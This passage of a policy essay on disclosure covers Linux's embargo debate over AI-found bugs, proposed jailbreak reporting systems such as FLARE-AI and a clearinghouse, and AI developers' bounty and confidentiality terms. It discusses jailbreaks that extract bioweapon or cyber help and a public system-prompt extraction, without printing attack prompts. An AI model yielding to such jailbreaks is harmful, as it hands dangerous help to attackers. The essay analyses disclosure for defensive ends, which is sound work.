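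The 99.9% is a figure of speech, and his remark about luck suggests that exceptions might be more common than it implies. If luck matters more than skill, two people running the same tool may well find different bugs. Tarreau answered on oss-security that a determined attacker can run even a small model again and again. That is plausible for a valuable target like the kernel, but less so for the thousands of small programs that few people search.

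Stanley's colleagues also objected that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that somebody else could find the bug with one amounts to saying that anyone can find any bug with enough time and money. They had a fair point that a bug that can be found isn't always easy to find, but Tarreau's success with a model on his own machine weakens their objection.

People who build products on open-source code had a different complaint. One participant on oss-security wrote that removing details from the notes attached to each change also hides security fixes from the companies that need to install them. Kroah-Hartman, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would eventually require projects to report their security fixes, so companies could follow that feed, though it was 18 months away. Until then, a less informative public notice hinders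 defenders as well as attackers. CISA and its partners also advised makers against this kind of quiet fix.

### The cost of handling reports in private

Stanley wanted to drop embargoes as much because of workload as because of rediscovery. Stanley wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams", and that managing every report privately was causing accidents that broke embargoes before fixes were ready. Many developers also relied on AI services so heavily that they resisted being told not to use them on secret bugs. Making reports public immediately would let a larger community help.

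Bachmeyer (2026) set out the trade-off most clearly in the same thread. Projects that take embargoes seriously must put effort into them, and that effort can delay the patch. If the second person to find the bug is honest, the project gets a duplicate report, but if they are a criminal, users get attacked "while you were carefully maintaining an embargo".

This argument does not require the bug to be widely known. It is persuasive for the minor bugs that people mistakenly send to security teams, which the kernel's developers say make up most of the reports they receive. It is much less persuasive for a flaw that would let strangers take over hospital servers, where a few extra hours of private work are a small burden compared with the possible harm.

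Moving reports to a public list also does nothing to stop worthless ones and only changes who has to read them. Bachmeyer reminded the list that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had cancelled its bug bounty because of excessive "AI slop". Submitting an AI-written report takes almost no effort, but a maintainer has to read it and check whether the bug exists. When a successful report earns money, sending many weak ones can be worthwhile. The DEF CON judges ran into a similar problem with their $50 payments for jailbreaks. Ending such payments removes the reason to send bad reports.

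A vendor posting as ROI AI proposed instead to keep reports private and use AI to filter them. It argued that publicity gives developers less time and helps attackers, and that duplicates are useful because they show which bugs to fix first. It also disputed how common duplicates were. In a later message, it wrote that it had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack and that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or duplicate (ROI AI, 2026).

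Bachmeyer replied that a filter might throw out a genuine report, and that the model doing the filtering might be the same one that had invented the bug. He added that silence proved little, since many maintainers had stopped telling people that their reports were invalid. Because the messages came from a sales address, he suspected he was arguing with "a slop machine tasked with promoting a product". The suggestion about priorities is good, whoever or whatever wrote it. Bachmeyer half agreed, saying that duplicate reports could be a signal to drop the embargo and fix the bug faster.

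The overload continues after developers accept a report. Each confirmed vulnerability can receive a CVE entry, which distributors and security managers must then assess. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that kernel maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed" by the number. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle in response. A public list can reduce duplicate reports but not the number of real bugs that need fixing.

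### Himanshu Anand on the 90-day deadline

The security researcher Himanshu Anand went further that spring and declared the 90-day deadline dead for software generally. In late April he had reported a serious flaw in an online shop's payment system. The company told him he was the eleventh person to report it and that the first report had arrived in March. He wondered how many others had found it and kept quiet, and concluded that the embargo mostly gave those people a head start.

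Eleven reports in about six weeks is strong evidence about that one flaw but weak evidence about flaws in general. He told the story because it was striking, and he did not say how many flaws only he had reported. The kernel team's figures are more informative because they cover everything that reached one list.

The story also doesn't show that publication would have been better. The company had known about the flaw for weeks without fixing it, but nobody else could repair its website, and a public announcement would have alerted dishonest shoppers to the flaw. A much shorter deadline might have helped. Anand mainly demanded that makers fix critical flaws immediately and that finders press for the shortest possible wait.

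His other examples came from Linux. One was Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the kernel for about nine years. A researcher had an idea about where to look, then used AI to search the relevant code in about an hour. Anand used the example to illustrate speed, but it also illustrates Tarreau's exception, because people without that idea had apparently missed the flaw for years. Under the kernel's rule, it would still count as public.

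Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws, became public about a week later. The finder had reported them privately at the end of April and agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors on May 7. Within hours, an outsider published details of one of the flaws, so the finder released everything, including attack code, before any distributor had a patch. According to Anand, Microsoft saw limited attacks within a day.

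Anand took this as proof that such secrets can no longer be kept. Peisach cited the same case in the kernel discussion to make nearly the opposite point, because the attack code and a dedicated website had drawn attention to a flaw that users could not yet patch. Both readings have some support. The embargo failed very quickly, but the finder had already posted fixes publicly, so the outsider may have learned of the flaw from them rather than finding it independently. The attacks Microsoft saw came after publication, a risk the kernel's ban on public reproducers is meant to reduce.

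### What happened after May

The kernel maintainers' workload did not fall. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that they could barely keep up, citing Kroah-Hartman's graph of a steep rise in kernel vulnerabilities. This is not a fair test of the rule, because AI tools were also improving and more people were using them.

Results that OpenAI announced in November are a better test of the claim that AI-found bugs are already known. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that people were already discussing a third of these issues in public. That overlap is large, but it leaves about two-thirds with no reported public discussion. Some of those may have been known privately, and OpenAI's specialised model may find bugs that ordinary tools miss. Still, the result fits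 Tarreau's hesitation better than Torvalds's "by definition".

Twice in October, Linux flaws became public before they were fixed. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws and reports them to makers, apparently meant to use the kernel's private mailing list but posted several unpatched vulnerabilities to the public one by mistake. Two had severity scores of 9.0 out of 10, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). A few days later, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) described six public Linux flaws, one with a working exploit and no merged fix. Neither report attributes the exposure to the May rule, and publishing a working exploit would go against that rule.

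Coopersmith (2026), writing on oss-security, said the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that help computers look up internet addresses, seemed to agree with Linux's approach. Google, by contrast, kept its 90-day deadline for Big Sleep.

Stanley started the debate by saying he was "sorely tempted" to give up on embargoes for AI-found bugs. He decided instead to keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes "unless necessary", and to be careful about using public AI services on bugs that remained secret. This approach leaves the embargo decision to people who know the software, but makes the outcome harder for a finder to predict. ROI AI complained that OpenStack had publicly disclosed a serious bug that ROI AI had reported, and wrote that it would not have reported the bug if it had known this would happen.

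## The case for a shared reporting system for jailbreaks

The Linux developers loosened an existing custom, but AI companies have never settled on one for jailbreaks. Some researchers therefore think these companies need a way to receive reports before anyone decides how long to keep a jailbreak secret. They want AI to have a reporting system like the one software developed over several decades through CERT/CC, bug bounties and international standards. Longpre and colleagues consider flaw reporting for AI "decades behind" flaw reporting for software.

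That is slightly too pessimistic. CERT/CC handled Kuszmar's jailbreaks much as it handles software flaws, though few people who find a jailbreak would persist long enough to get CERT/CC involved.

### Standard reports and safe harbour

In March 2025 Longpre and Appel summarised three proposals from discussions among evaluators, developers and others. People who test AI systems would follow a checklist for good-faith research and file their findings in a standard form. Developers would protect these testers and pay bounties for flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would help pass each report to everyone the flaw affected.

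Safe harbour matters because a researcher can't test for a jailbreak without asking the model for things it should refuse, which breaks developers' usage policies. The developer could then close the researcher's account or take legal action. Bugcrowd quotes the group's warning that terms of service "may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection", and a ban on automatic collection could easily cover automated red-teaming. Bugcrowd supports safe harbour and the coordination centre, though it runs bounty programmes and could gain business from both proposals.

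Many companies already promise safe harbour to people who report software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not clearly protect someone who reports a jailbreak, because the programmes offering them often exclude jailbreaks. Companies could easily fix this by widening their promises, but each promise would bind only the company that made it, not prosecutors. That limit matters most when a model produces child sexual abuse material, since merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.

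Developers also need to be able to distinguish a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one after getting caught. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted testers free access to the latest model and its classifiers through a separate account name, which they may use only for authorised testing. This works for people the company already knows about. Somebody who finds a flaw by accident, as Kuszmar did, can show good faith only by reporting it promptly, which requires a place to report it.

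Appel was optimistic that developers would adopt the proposals, and the team was talking to possible partners about piloting the coordination centre. Longpre was more cautious and told Myers, who wrote about the project for Stanford, "This can't just be a framework on paper".

### FLARE-AI, from one form to many recipients

The group's reporting tool, FLARE-AI, came out as a free demonstration in July 2026. To design it, Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one from MITRE.

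Longer forms were not always more useful. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the finder had accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two forms, from CERT/CC and Google, asked whether the flaw was already public, which recipients called critical for deciding what to deal with first.

The researchers picked the most discussed systems and counted OpenAI twice, so these totals are only a rough guide. More tellingly, many of the people they talked to who look for AI flaws had never heard of the reporting channels OpenAI and Anthropic already offered.

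Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. The researchers wanted a form short enough not to put people off, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. The compromise is a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, which hides questions that don't apply.

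Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT. To report it through FLARE-AI, the researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Otherwise the researcher names the affected models, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and adds any evidence. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests the developers of both named models as recipients, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The researcher then chooses who receives the report, or downloads the file and sends it personally.

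A shared reporting system could save people who report jailbreaks a lot of work. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

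At launch, though, FLARE-AI had yet to deliver most of that saving. Zhu and her co-authors wrote that it sent reports directly only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them, without giving an exact number. For other organizations, it gave the finder a list of suggested recipients and a file to send them. One of the working connections is with CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This is probably the most useful connection, because CERT/CC can contact companies that have not signed up. Longpre and colleagues left for future research whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster.

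### A clearinghouse that grades and follows up

FLARE-AI delivers a report but doesn't assess how serious the flaw is or check whether anyone acts on the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that would do both. In their August 2026 essay, they also ask developers for some changes that could be made before such an organisation exists.

Developers would publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for a biologist or security specialist to tell whether a finding qualified as severe. Ideally, finders could appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would be counted in published statistics. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product. Confidentiality agreements would be narrower,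 and developers would regularly share jailbreak data and countermeasures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement for such sharing among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement.

The clearinghouse would take reports from outsiders, verify their identities, and grade every submission against one rubric with help from specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. That would avoid a repeat of 2025, when CERT/CC told some developers about a shared jailbreak weeks before others. After a limited embargo, the finder could publish, with credit and a bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long the developer took to fix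 them.

Gleave stands to benefit from the idea, since FAR.AI does the kind of testing that a clearinghouse would need to buy. He is also unusually well placed to judge the current system, because FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. Yet he says that developers still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers without such connections are unlikely to be treated better.

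Google does not think jailbreaks belong in a disclosure programme. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a jailbreak's method. They also dispute that fixes require long-term efforts, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if Google is right that repairs are slow, that is a reason to allow more time for them, not to make jailbreaks hard to report.

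### British support, with cautions

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) cautiously welcomed public reporting programmes in 2025, in a joint post that the institute titled *From bugs to bypasses*. They call jailbreaks and similar techniques "safeguard bypasses". According to Professional Security, their advice covers bounty and disclosure programmes and draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest.

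The agencies covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* supported programmes that let outsiders report jailbreaks. They hoped these would help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage a culture of responsible disclosure. They left open how public the programmes should be, although the headline makes it sound as if they wanted jailbreaks published.

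They also advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Otherwise, developers may pay outsiders to rediscover known problems.

The agencies cautioned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, that developers need good basic security first, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They were also unsure how to judge a flaw's severity when nobody knows where a model will be used. A jailbreak that is trivial in a public chatbot might be serious in an assistant that can read a company's email. These cautions are sensible, and the workload is a reason to hire staff before opening a programme. An inbox that sends only automated replies, like the one Barton-Cooper encountered at xAI, may be worse than none because the finder loses time waiting for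 an answer.

### Anthropic's cyber channel and its alternatives

In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get cybersecurity help from Claude Fable 5. This programme comes closest to what the reformers want. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who otherwise criticise developers' channels, approve of its terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and finders can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The terms also explicitly allow finders to tell other affected developers.

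These terms resemble those for ordinary software flaws. In its main bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation first. If the cyber channel works the same way, it lacks the most important feature of Project Zero's system, a fixed deadline. The cyber channel also pays nothing, so it relies on finders who want credit or a safer model.

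Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains why Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks than about those involving weapons. The company set up the channel after the US government reportedly forced it to suspend Fable 5 over the model's cyber capabilities. Pressure may explain the timing, but there is also a plausible safety reason for the difference, because software makers can patch a vulnerability that a model reveals and no similar fix exists for instructions for making a pathogen.

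The main dedicated channels for jailbreaks in 2026 are narrow:

| Channel | Who can report | Top reward | In place as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | August 2026 |
| Anthropic web form, universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Anyone | None listed | January 2026 |
| Anthropic bounty, universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | May 2026 |
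| OpenAI bounty, universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | August 2026 |

The web form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page may be an exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak safely. Anthropic may have withdrawn the form by August, or Barton-Cooper and Gleave may have missed it or thought it inadequate. If two specialists did miss it, that would support Longpre and colleagues' finding that reporting channels are hard to find.

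These programmes do not all clearly cover the newest models. Anthropic's announcement of the cyber channel names Fable 5 but not its successor, Fable 5.2. OpenAI says its bounty covers frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", which should include GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's broader safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company periodically runs private campaigns for particular harms. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had no dedicated jailbreak programme in August, although SpaceXAI listed an email address for problems with its models. Somebody who finds a cyber jailbreak in a Google model can still report it to CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI.

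In November, OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for reporting medium, high and critical software flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The article does not mention any increase for jailbreaks.

### Whether a clearinghouse could handle machine-made reports

A clearinghouse would open just as automated red-teaming makes jailbreaks easy to produce. If a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, one person with a script could submit most of them in a week. FLARE-AI might make this worse, because a worthless report that would once have gone to one developer could reach a dozen.

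The researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies. Grouping could work well for jailbreaks, since a developer that can block a whole class from a few examples does not need to study every variant. A central organisation would also need to sort the reports only once for all developers, much as Gold Eagle removes duplicate findings for software.

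Someone would still have to check the remaining reports. The best evidence on how many reports people can check comes from Anthropic's record of the software flaws its models find, which outside firms help validate before people send them to maintainers. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, compared with 1,596 vulnerabilities in May. Human review can evidently handle thousands of reports, at least with Anthropic's funding. But Anthropic knew of only 629 patches, about 12% of the total. A jailbreak clearinghouse would find it easier to get flaws fixed, since the companies receiving its reports are mostly rich and do not rely on volunteers.

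The harder part is judging whether an answer is dangerous. A reviewer can often run code to see whether a software flaw is real, but judging a model's advice about a pathogen takes a biologist whom the clearinghouse trusts with the material, and such people are scarce. A clearinghouse that took only severe, universal jailbreaks could probably cope, but one that accepted every kind of flaw, as FLARE-AI does, would need a lot of filtering.

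Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also require submitters to prove who they are. This would make it easy to exclude anyone who kept sending worthless reports, but it conflicts with FLARE-AI's promise of anonymity and would discourage finders who fear losing their accounts. A sensible compromise might be to require identification only from people who want payment or send many reports.

### Who would pay

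Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund the bounties, but they don't say who would pay for staff, specialists and secure storage. At OpenAI's current rate of $50,000 each, bounties for 200 universal jailbreaks in one model would cost $10 million. Large developers could afford that, but much of the money would be wasted if most of the 200 exploited the same weakness. Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, and a clearinghouse would need a similar rule and somebody to apply it. OpenAI's software bounty now pays extra for high-quality reports, which might also discourage people from submitting in bulk.

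Industry funding could compromise the independence that makes a clearinghouse worth having. A company that supplied a quarter of the budget could threaten to leave after an embarrassing grade. Fixing contributions for several years would weaken that threat. Government money would avoid the threat, as it did for CERT/CC, but may be less dependable than it looks. *Policy Pulse* noted in May 2026 that an 11-month contract extension for the CVE programme had run out in March, and it was still watching for a decision on the next year's funding.

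### Whether the store could leak

A central collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a target for theft. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they designed FLARE-AI to avoid keeping reports. It can produce a report without storing it on a server. When it delivers reports, it is designed to send developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

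This reduces the risk of one catastrophic theft, but each developer that receives a report still has its own copy. A clearinghouse would find it harder to avoid storing reports, because it would have to grade them, recognise duplicates and, under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, host shared data for training classifiers. Their plan would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential even after the embargo ended.

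Valuable collections of jailbreaks already exist. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, says it tests every model "against everything that has ever worked" and had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the model returned to service. Developers presumably keep their own collections. A clearinghouse would therefore add less risk than it first appears, though it would put jailbreaks for many models in one place.

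The answers a jailbreak elicits may be more dangerous to store than the jailbreak itself, because correct weapon instructions remain just as useful after developers block the jailbreak. A clearinghouse could delete the answers after a specialist has graded them and keep only the method and the score.

### Whether developers would have to act

FLARE-AI is voluntary, and nothing in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan could force a company to join or to fix a flaw. The EU's AI Act will require reports of some incidents involving high-risk systems, but a jailbreak that nobody has misused is not an incident. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators in any case.

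Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely mainly on publicity. If the clearinghouse published each company's record, customers and lawmakers could see which companies were slow, and governments would have data to base compulsory deadlines on later. Project Zero takes a similar approach, but its threat is stronger because it can publish the technical details of an unfixed flaw. A clearinghouse would hardly publish a working jailbreak that helps people make weapons, so it could reveal only that a certain model had had a severe, unfixed jailbreak for, say, 100 days. That would still embarrass a company that advertises its safety to business customers.

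Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports because a record that they knew about a danger might help somebody sue them for negligence. An independent record would remove this reason to ignore reports, since developers could no longer claim ignorance. But fear of lawsuits could also persuade them not to take part in a shared system.

The developers whose participation is most needed are likely to participate least. The developers in FLARE-AI's consultation included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not xAI or any Chinese company. A clearinghouse could still send reports to the absent companies, but they might dispute the findings, as DeepSeek did with CERT/CC's. If the model has open weights, even a cooperative developer can fix only the next version.

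## The cases for confidential handling of jailbreaks and for immediate publication

Even a well-run reporting system would leave each developer free to decide which jailbreaks it wants to hear about and what the finder may say afterwards. As recently as August 2024, when Anthropic started paying invited hackers for universal jailbreaks, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay well for the most dangerous jailbreaks, provided the finder keeps quiet about them. Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme. Some finders reject both arrangements and post what they find.

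### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google started paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks from the beginning. Writing for the company in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who wrote it, which makes it hard to say who is harmed. That is a sensible reason to ignore a user who tricks a chatbot into being rude, but it fails when the chatbot's answer helps the user poison people outside the session.

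They also wrote that duplicate jailbreaks are hard to recognise, which is a problem because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. The DEF CON judges, who stopped paying for single jailbreaks within a day, would probably understand the difficulty. But this is an argument against paying for reports, and Google could accept them without paying.

Their last reason was that a model may have "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks", so that "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible". If so, Google can't expect to fix them all, but it can still block the most effective ones, and it needs to hear about them to do so.

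In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate programme with rewards of up to $20,000, but still excluded content-related issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing" them. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained that Google prefers reports through its feedback buttons because these record the model's version and the user's context, which staff need to diagnose the behaviour and plan "long-term, model-wide safety training".

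These details matter because Google's staff struggle to reproduce reports. When a bad answer doesn't reappear, Brown and Jaycox wrote, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the answer comes up only "about once every hundred times". Still, Google could collect the same details on a form that also had room for the jailbreak's method. Brown and Jaycox planned grants for researchers to study how to grade jailbreaks and spot duplicates, so they evidently thought some of the obstacles were temporary.

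Google restricts publication less than its rivals do. It asks for reasonable notice and time to fix a flaw, but as Brown and Jaycox put it, "we buy bugs, not silence". Google does not pay people who find jailbreaks in its models, and they sign no promise to keep them secret.

### What 264 companies' policies cover

Most companies that mention jailbreaks refuse reports of them, as Google does. Piao and colleagues took 264 AI companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched company websites, bounty platforms and the wider web for a way to report flaws. Of these companies, 36% have no reporting channel, about 40% pay for reports, 16% publish rules but pay nothing, and 8% give little more than an email address.

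Only 48 companies mention AI flaws, and just 11 mention jailbreaks. Three of those 11 accept reports of them, but the study's resulting figure of 27% is uncertain because it rests on so few companies. The bigger problem for a finder is that the other companies say nothing about jailbreaks, so the finder can't know in advance whether they want the report. Companies that build the underlying models do better than the rest. About half mention AI flaws, and only 8% have no reporting channel.

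The study also collected companies' reasons for refusing reports of various AI flaws. Eight companies saw no demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for the product. Only two, including OpenAI, argued that such flaws could not be patched. Most of the objections were therefore about whether the problem was a security matter at all. Piao and colleagues compare this to spell-checkers, since nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting abusive letters. The comparison works for most bad answers, because the abusive person would have written the letter anyway, but it works poorly when a model supplies knowledge its user lacked.

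Archived versions of the policies show 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The travel site Tripadvisor made the first in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product. Seven companies made changes in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. Companies revised what they accept about twice as often as what they refuse. The study ended before Anthropic opened its cyber channel and OpenAI made its biological bounty permanent, so it probably understates what the leading developers accept now.

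Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accept reports about such content. The policies focus on technical matters such as stolen data and copied models. Part of this gap arises because the database relies heavily on journalists, who report a false answer about a politician but may never learn that someone used a chatbot to steal data or get help with a weapon. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the public complains about than of which flaws are most dangerous.

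### Why Anthropic and OpenAI ask for silence

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks that extract help with biological weapons, but only if the finder first signs a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", the test questions, or details of the classifiers and models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the application page for a bounty that opened in April, has a broader rule: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI (2026) kept the agreement in July, when it made the bounty permanent and doubled the reward.

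Anthropic's terms set no end date for confidentiality, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' restrictions as indefinite. Anthropic gives other companies much less time to keep their own flaws secret. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published by Anthropic in November, cuts that time from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic also places fewer restrictions on people who find ordinary security flaws in its own systems. It supports their right to publish once the timing is agreed, and it promises that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures" when similar flaws are reported to other companies.

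The best defence of this difference is that publishing a jailbreak can do harm that publishing a repaired software flaw cannot. Once users have installed an update, details of the old flaw are mostly useless against them. A jailbreak that one developer has blocked may work again after small changes, as Kuszmar's did, or may still work on a rival's model. If it has already produced correct instructions for making a pathogen, blocking it does not take them back. The same problem arose with the H5N1 papers.

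Anthropic also has good reason to keep secret some of what it shows participants. It gives them a set of harmful biological questions that the jailbreak should get the model to answer, and a leaked copy might show an attacker what specialists consider most important. In an earlier round, announced in May 2025 in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants attacked classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly.

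All of this justifies keeping prompts, answers, test questions and unreleased defences secret, but not stopping a finder from saying, a year after the repair, that a certain model once had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's phrase "even resolved ones" appears to prohibit that statement too.

### Objections to the agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements do more for developers' reputations than for public safety. Governments and customers can't learn how many jailbreaks participants found, or how long the repairs took, unless the developer tells them. Anthropic could release such figures because it reserves the right to publish whatever participants submit, but participants can't release them if Anthropic doesn't.

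A more serious problem is that the agreements may prevent a finder from warning other developers. Suppose a researcher wins $35,000 for a jailbreak in Claude and then discovers that it also works on Gemini. Anthropic's terms require express consent before the researcher tells anyone outside the programme, and Google may keep running a vulnerable model in the meantime. Anthropic might pass on the warning itself through the Frontier Model Forum, but the researcher could not check whether it had. The safety argument for confidentiality counts against the agreement in this case, because silence leaves the same dangerous answers available from another model. Anthropic could easily fix this, since it already lets finders warn other companies under its cyber channel.

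The developers also grade the submissions. Anthropic decides what counts as substantial harmful information at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric, and OpenAI decides whether a partial success earns anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers often advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade low. On Hacker News, a technology discussion site, commenters on OpenAI's bounty complained that participants who had signed the nondisclosure agreement (NDA) would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. One wrote that the subject suited them well but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

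Anthropic's partial reply is that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It has published a draft framework for cyber jailbreaks and asked for criticism. But the confidentiality agreements apply to biological jailbreaks, and people who find those still can't see the rubric.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Fifty thousand dollars is a fairly good reason to sign for people who expect to win it, but a bad one for everyone else, who must accept the same restrictions and may get nothing.

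Under the narrower agreements Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would preserve almost everything the safety argument requires, and developers would mainly lose control over embarrassing news.

### The case for posting at once

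Many jailbreakers publish on X instead of signing, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The simplest reason is that private reports can go unanswered. Barton-Cooper got no reply to his 2025 report, which he had sent to the address that xAI's bounty rules give for problems with its models. Waiting longer would have achieved nothing, because xAI had not committed to reply and faced no deadline.

He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence. In support, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI worried about liability, but xAI was the company that failed to answer, and poor staffing would explain its silence just as well.

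Another finder lost patience with Anthropic and, after waiting 94 days, published an account of a flaw in May 2026. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* came with a technical paper and the full correspondence. The finder complains that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on day 58 with the flaw intact. The title calls the period "94 Days of Non-Response", although the record includes two replies from Anthropic. Nobody else has confirmed the account, so it is stronger evidence that the finder was frustrated than that Anthropic was negligent. Because the finder waited slightly longer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, the case is closer to a private report with a deadline than to immediate publication.

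Finders also post jailbreaks to get credit and to put pressure on developers. A successful post brings recognition the same day, while participants in Anthropic's biological bounty are allowed to say only that they took part. For someone hoping to build a career, a public record of jailbreaks could be worth more than an uncertain prize.

Public posts about jailbreaks get a response. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, probably the best-known public jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted its alleged system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic publicly disputed the claim, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. 0DIN's private collection of jailbreaks for the same model attracted far less notice. However, attention doesn't guarantee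 a prompt repair, because a developer that feels unfairly accused may spend its first days arguing over whether the jailbreak is real.

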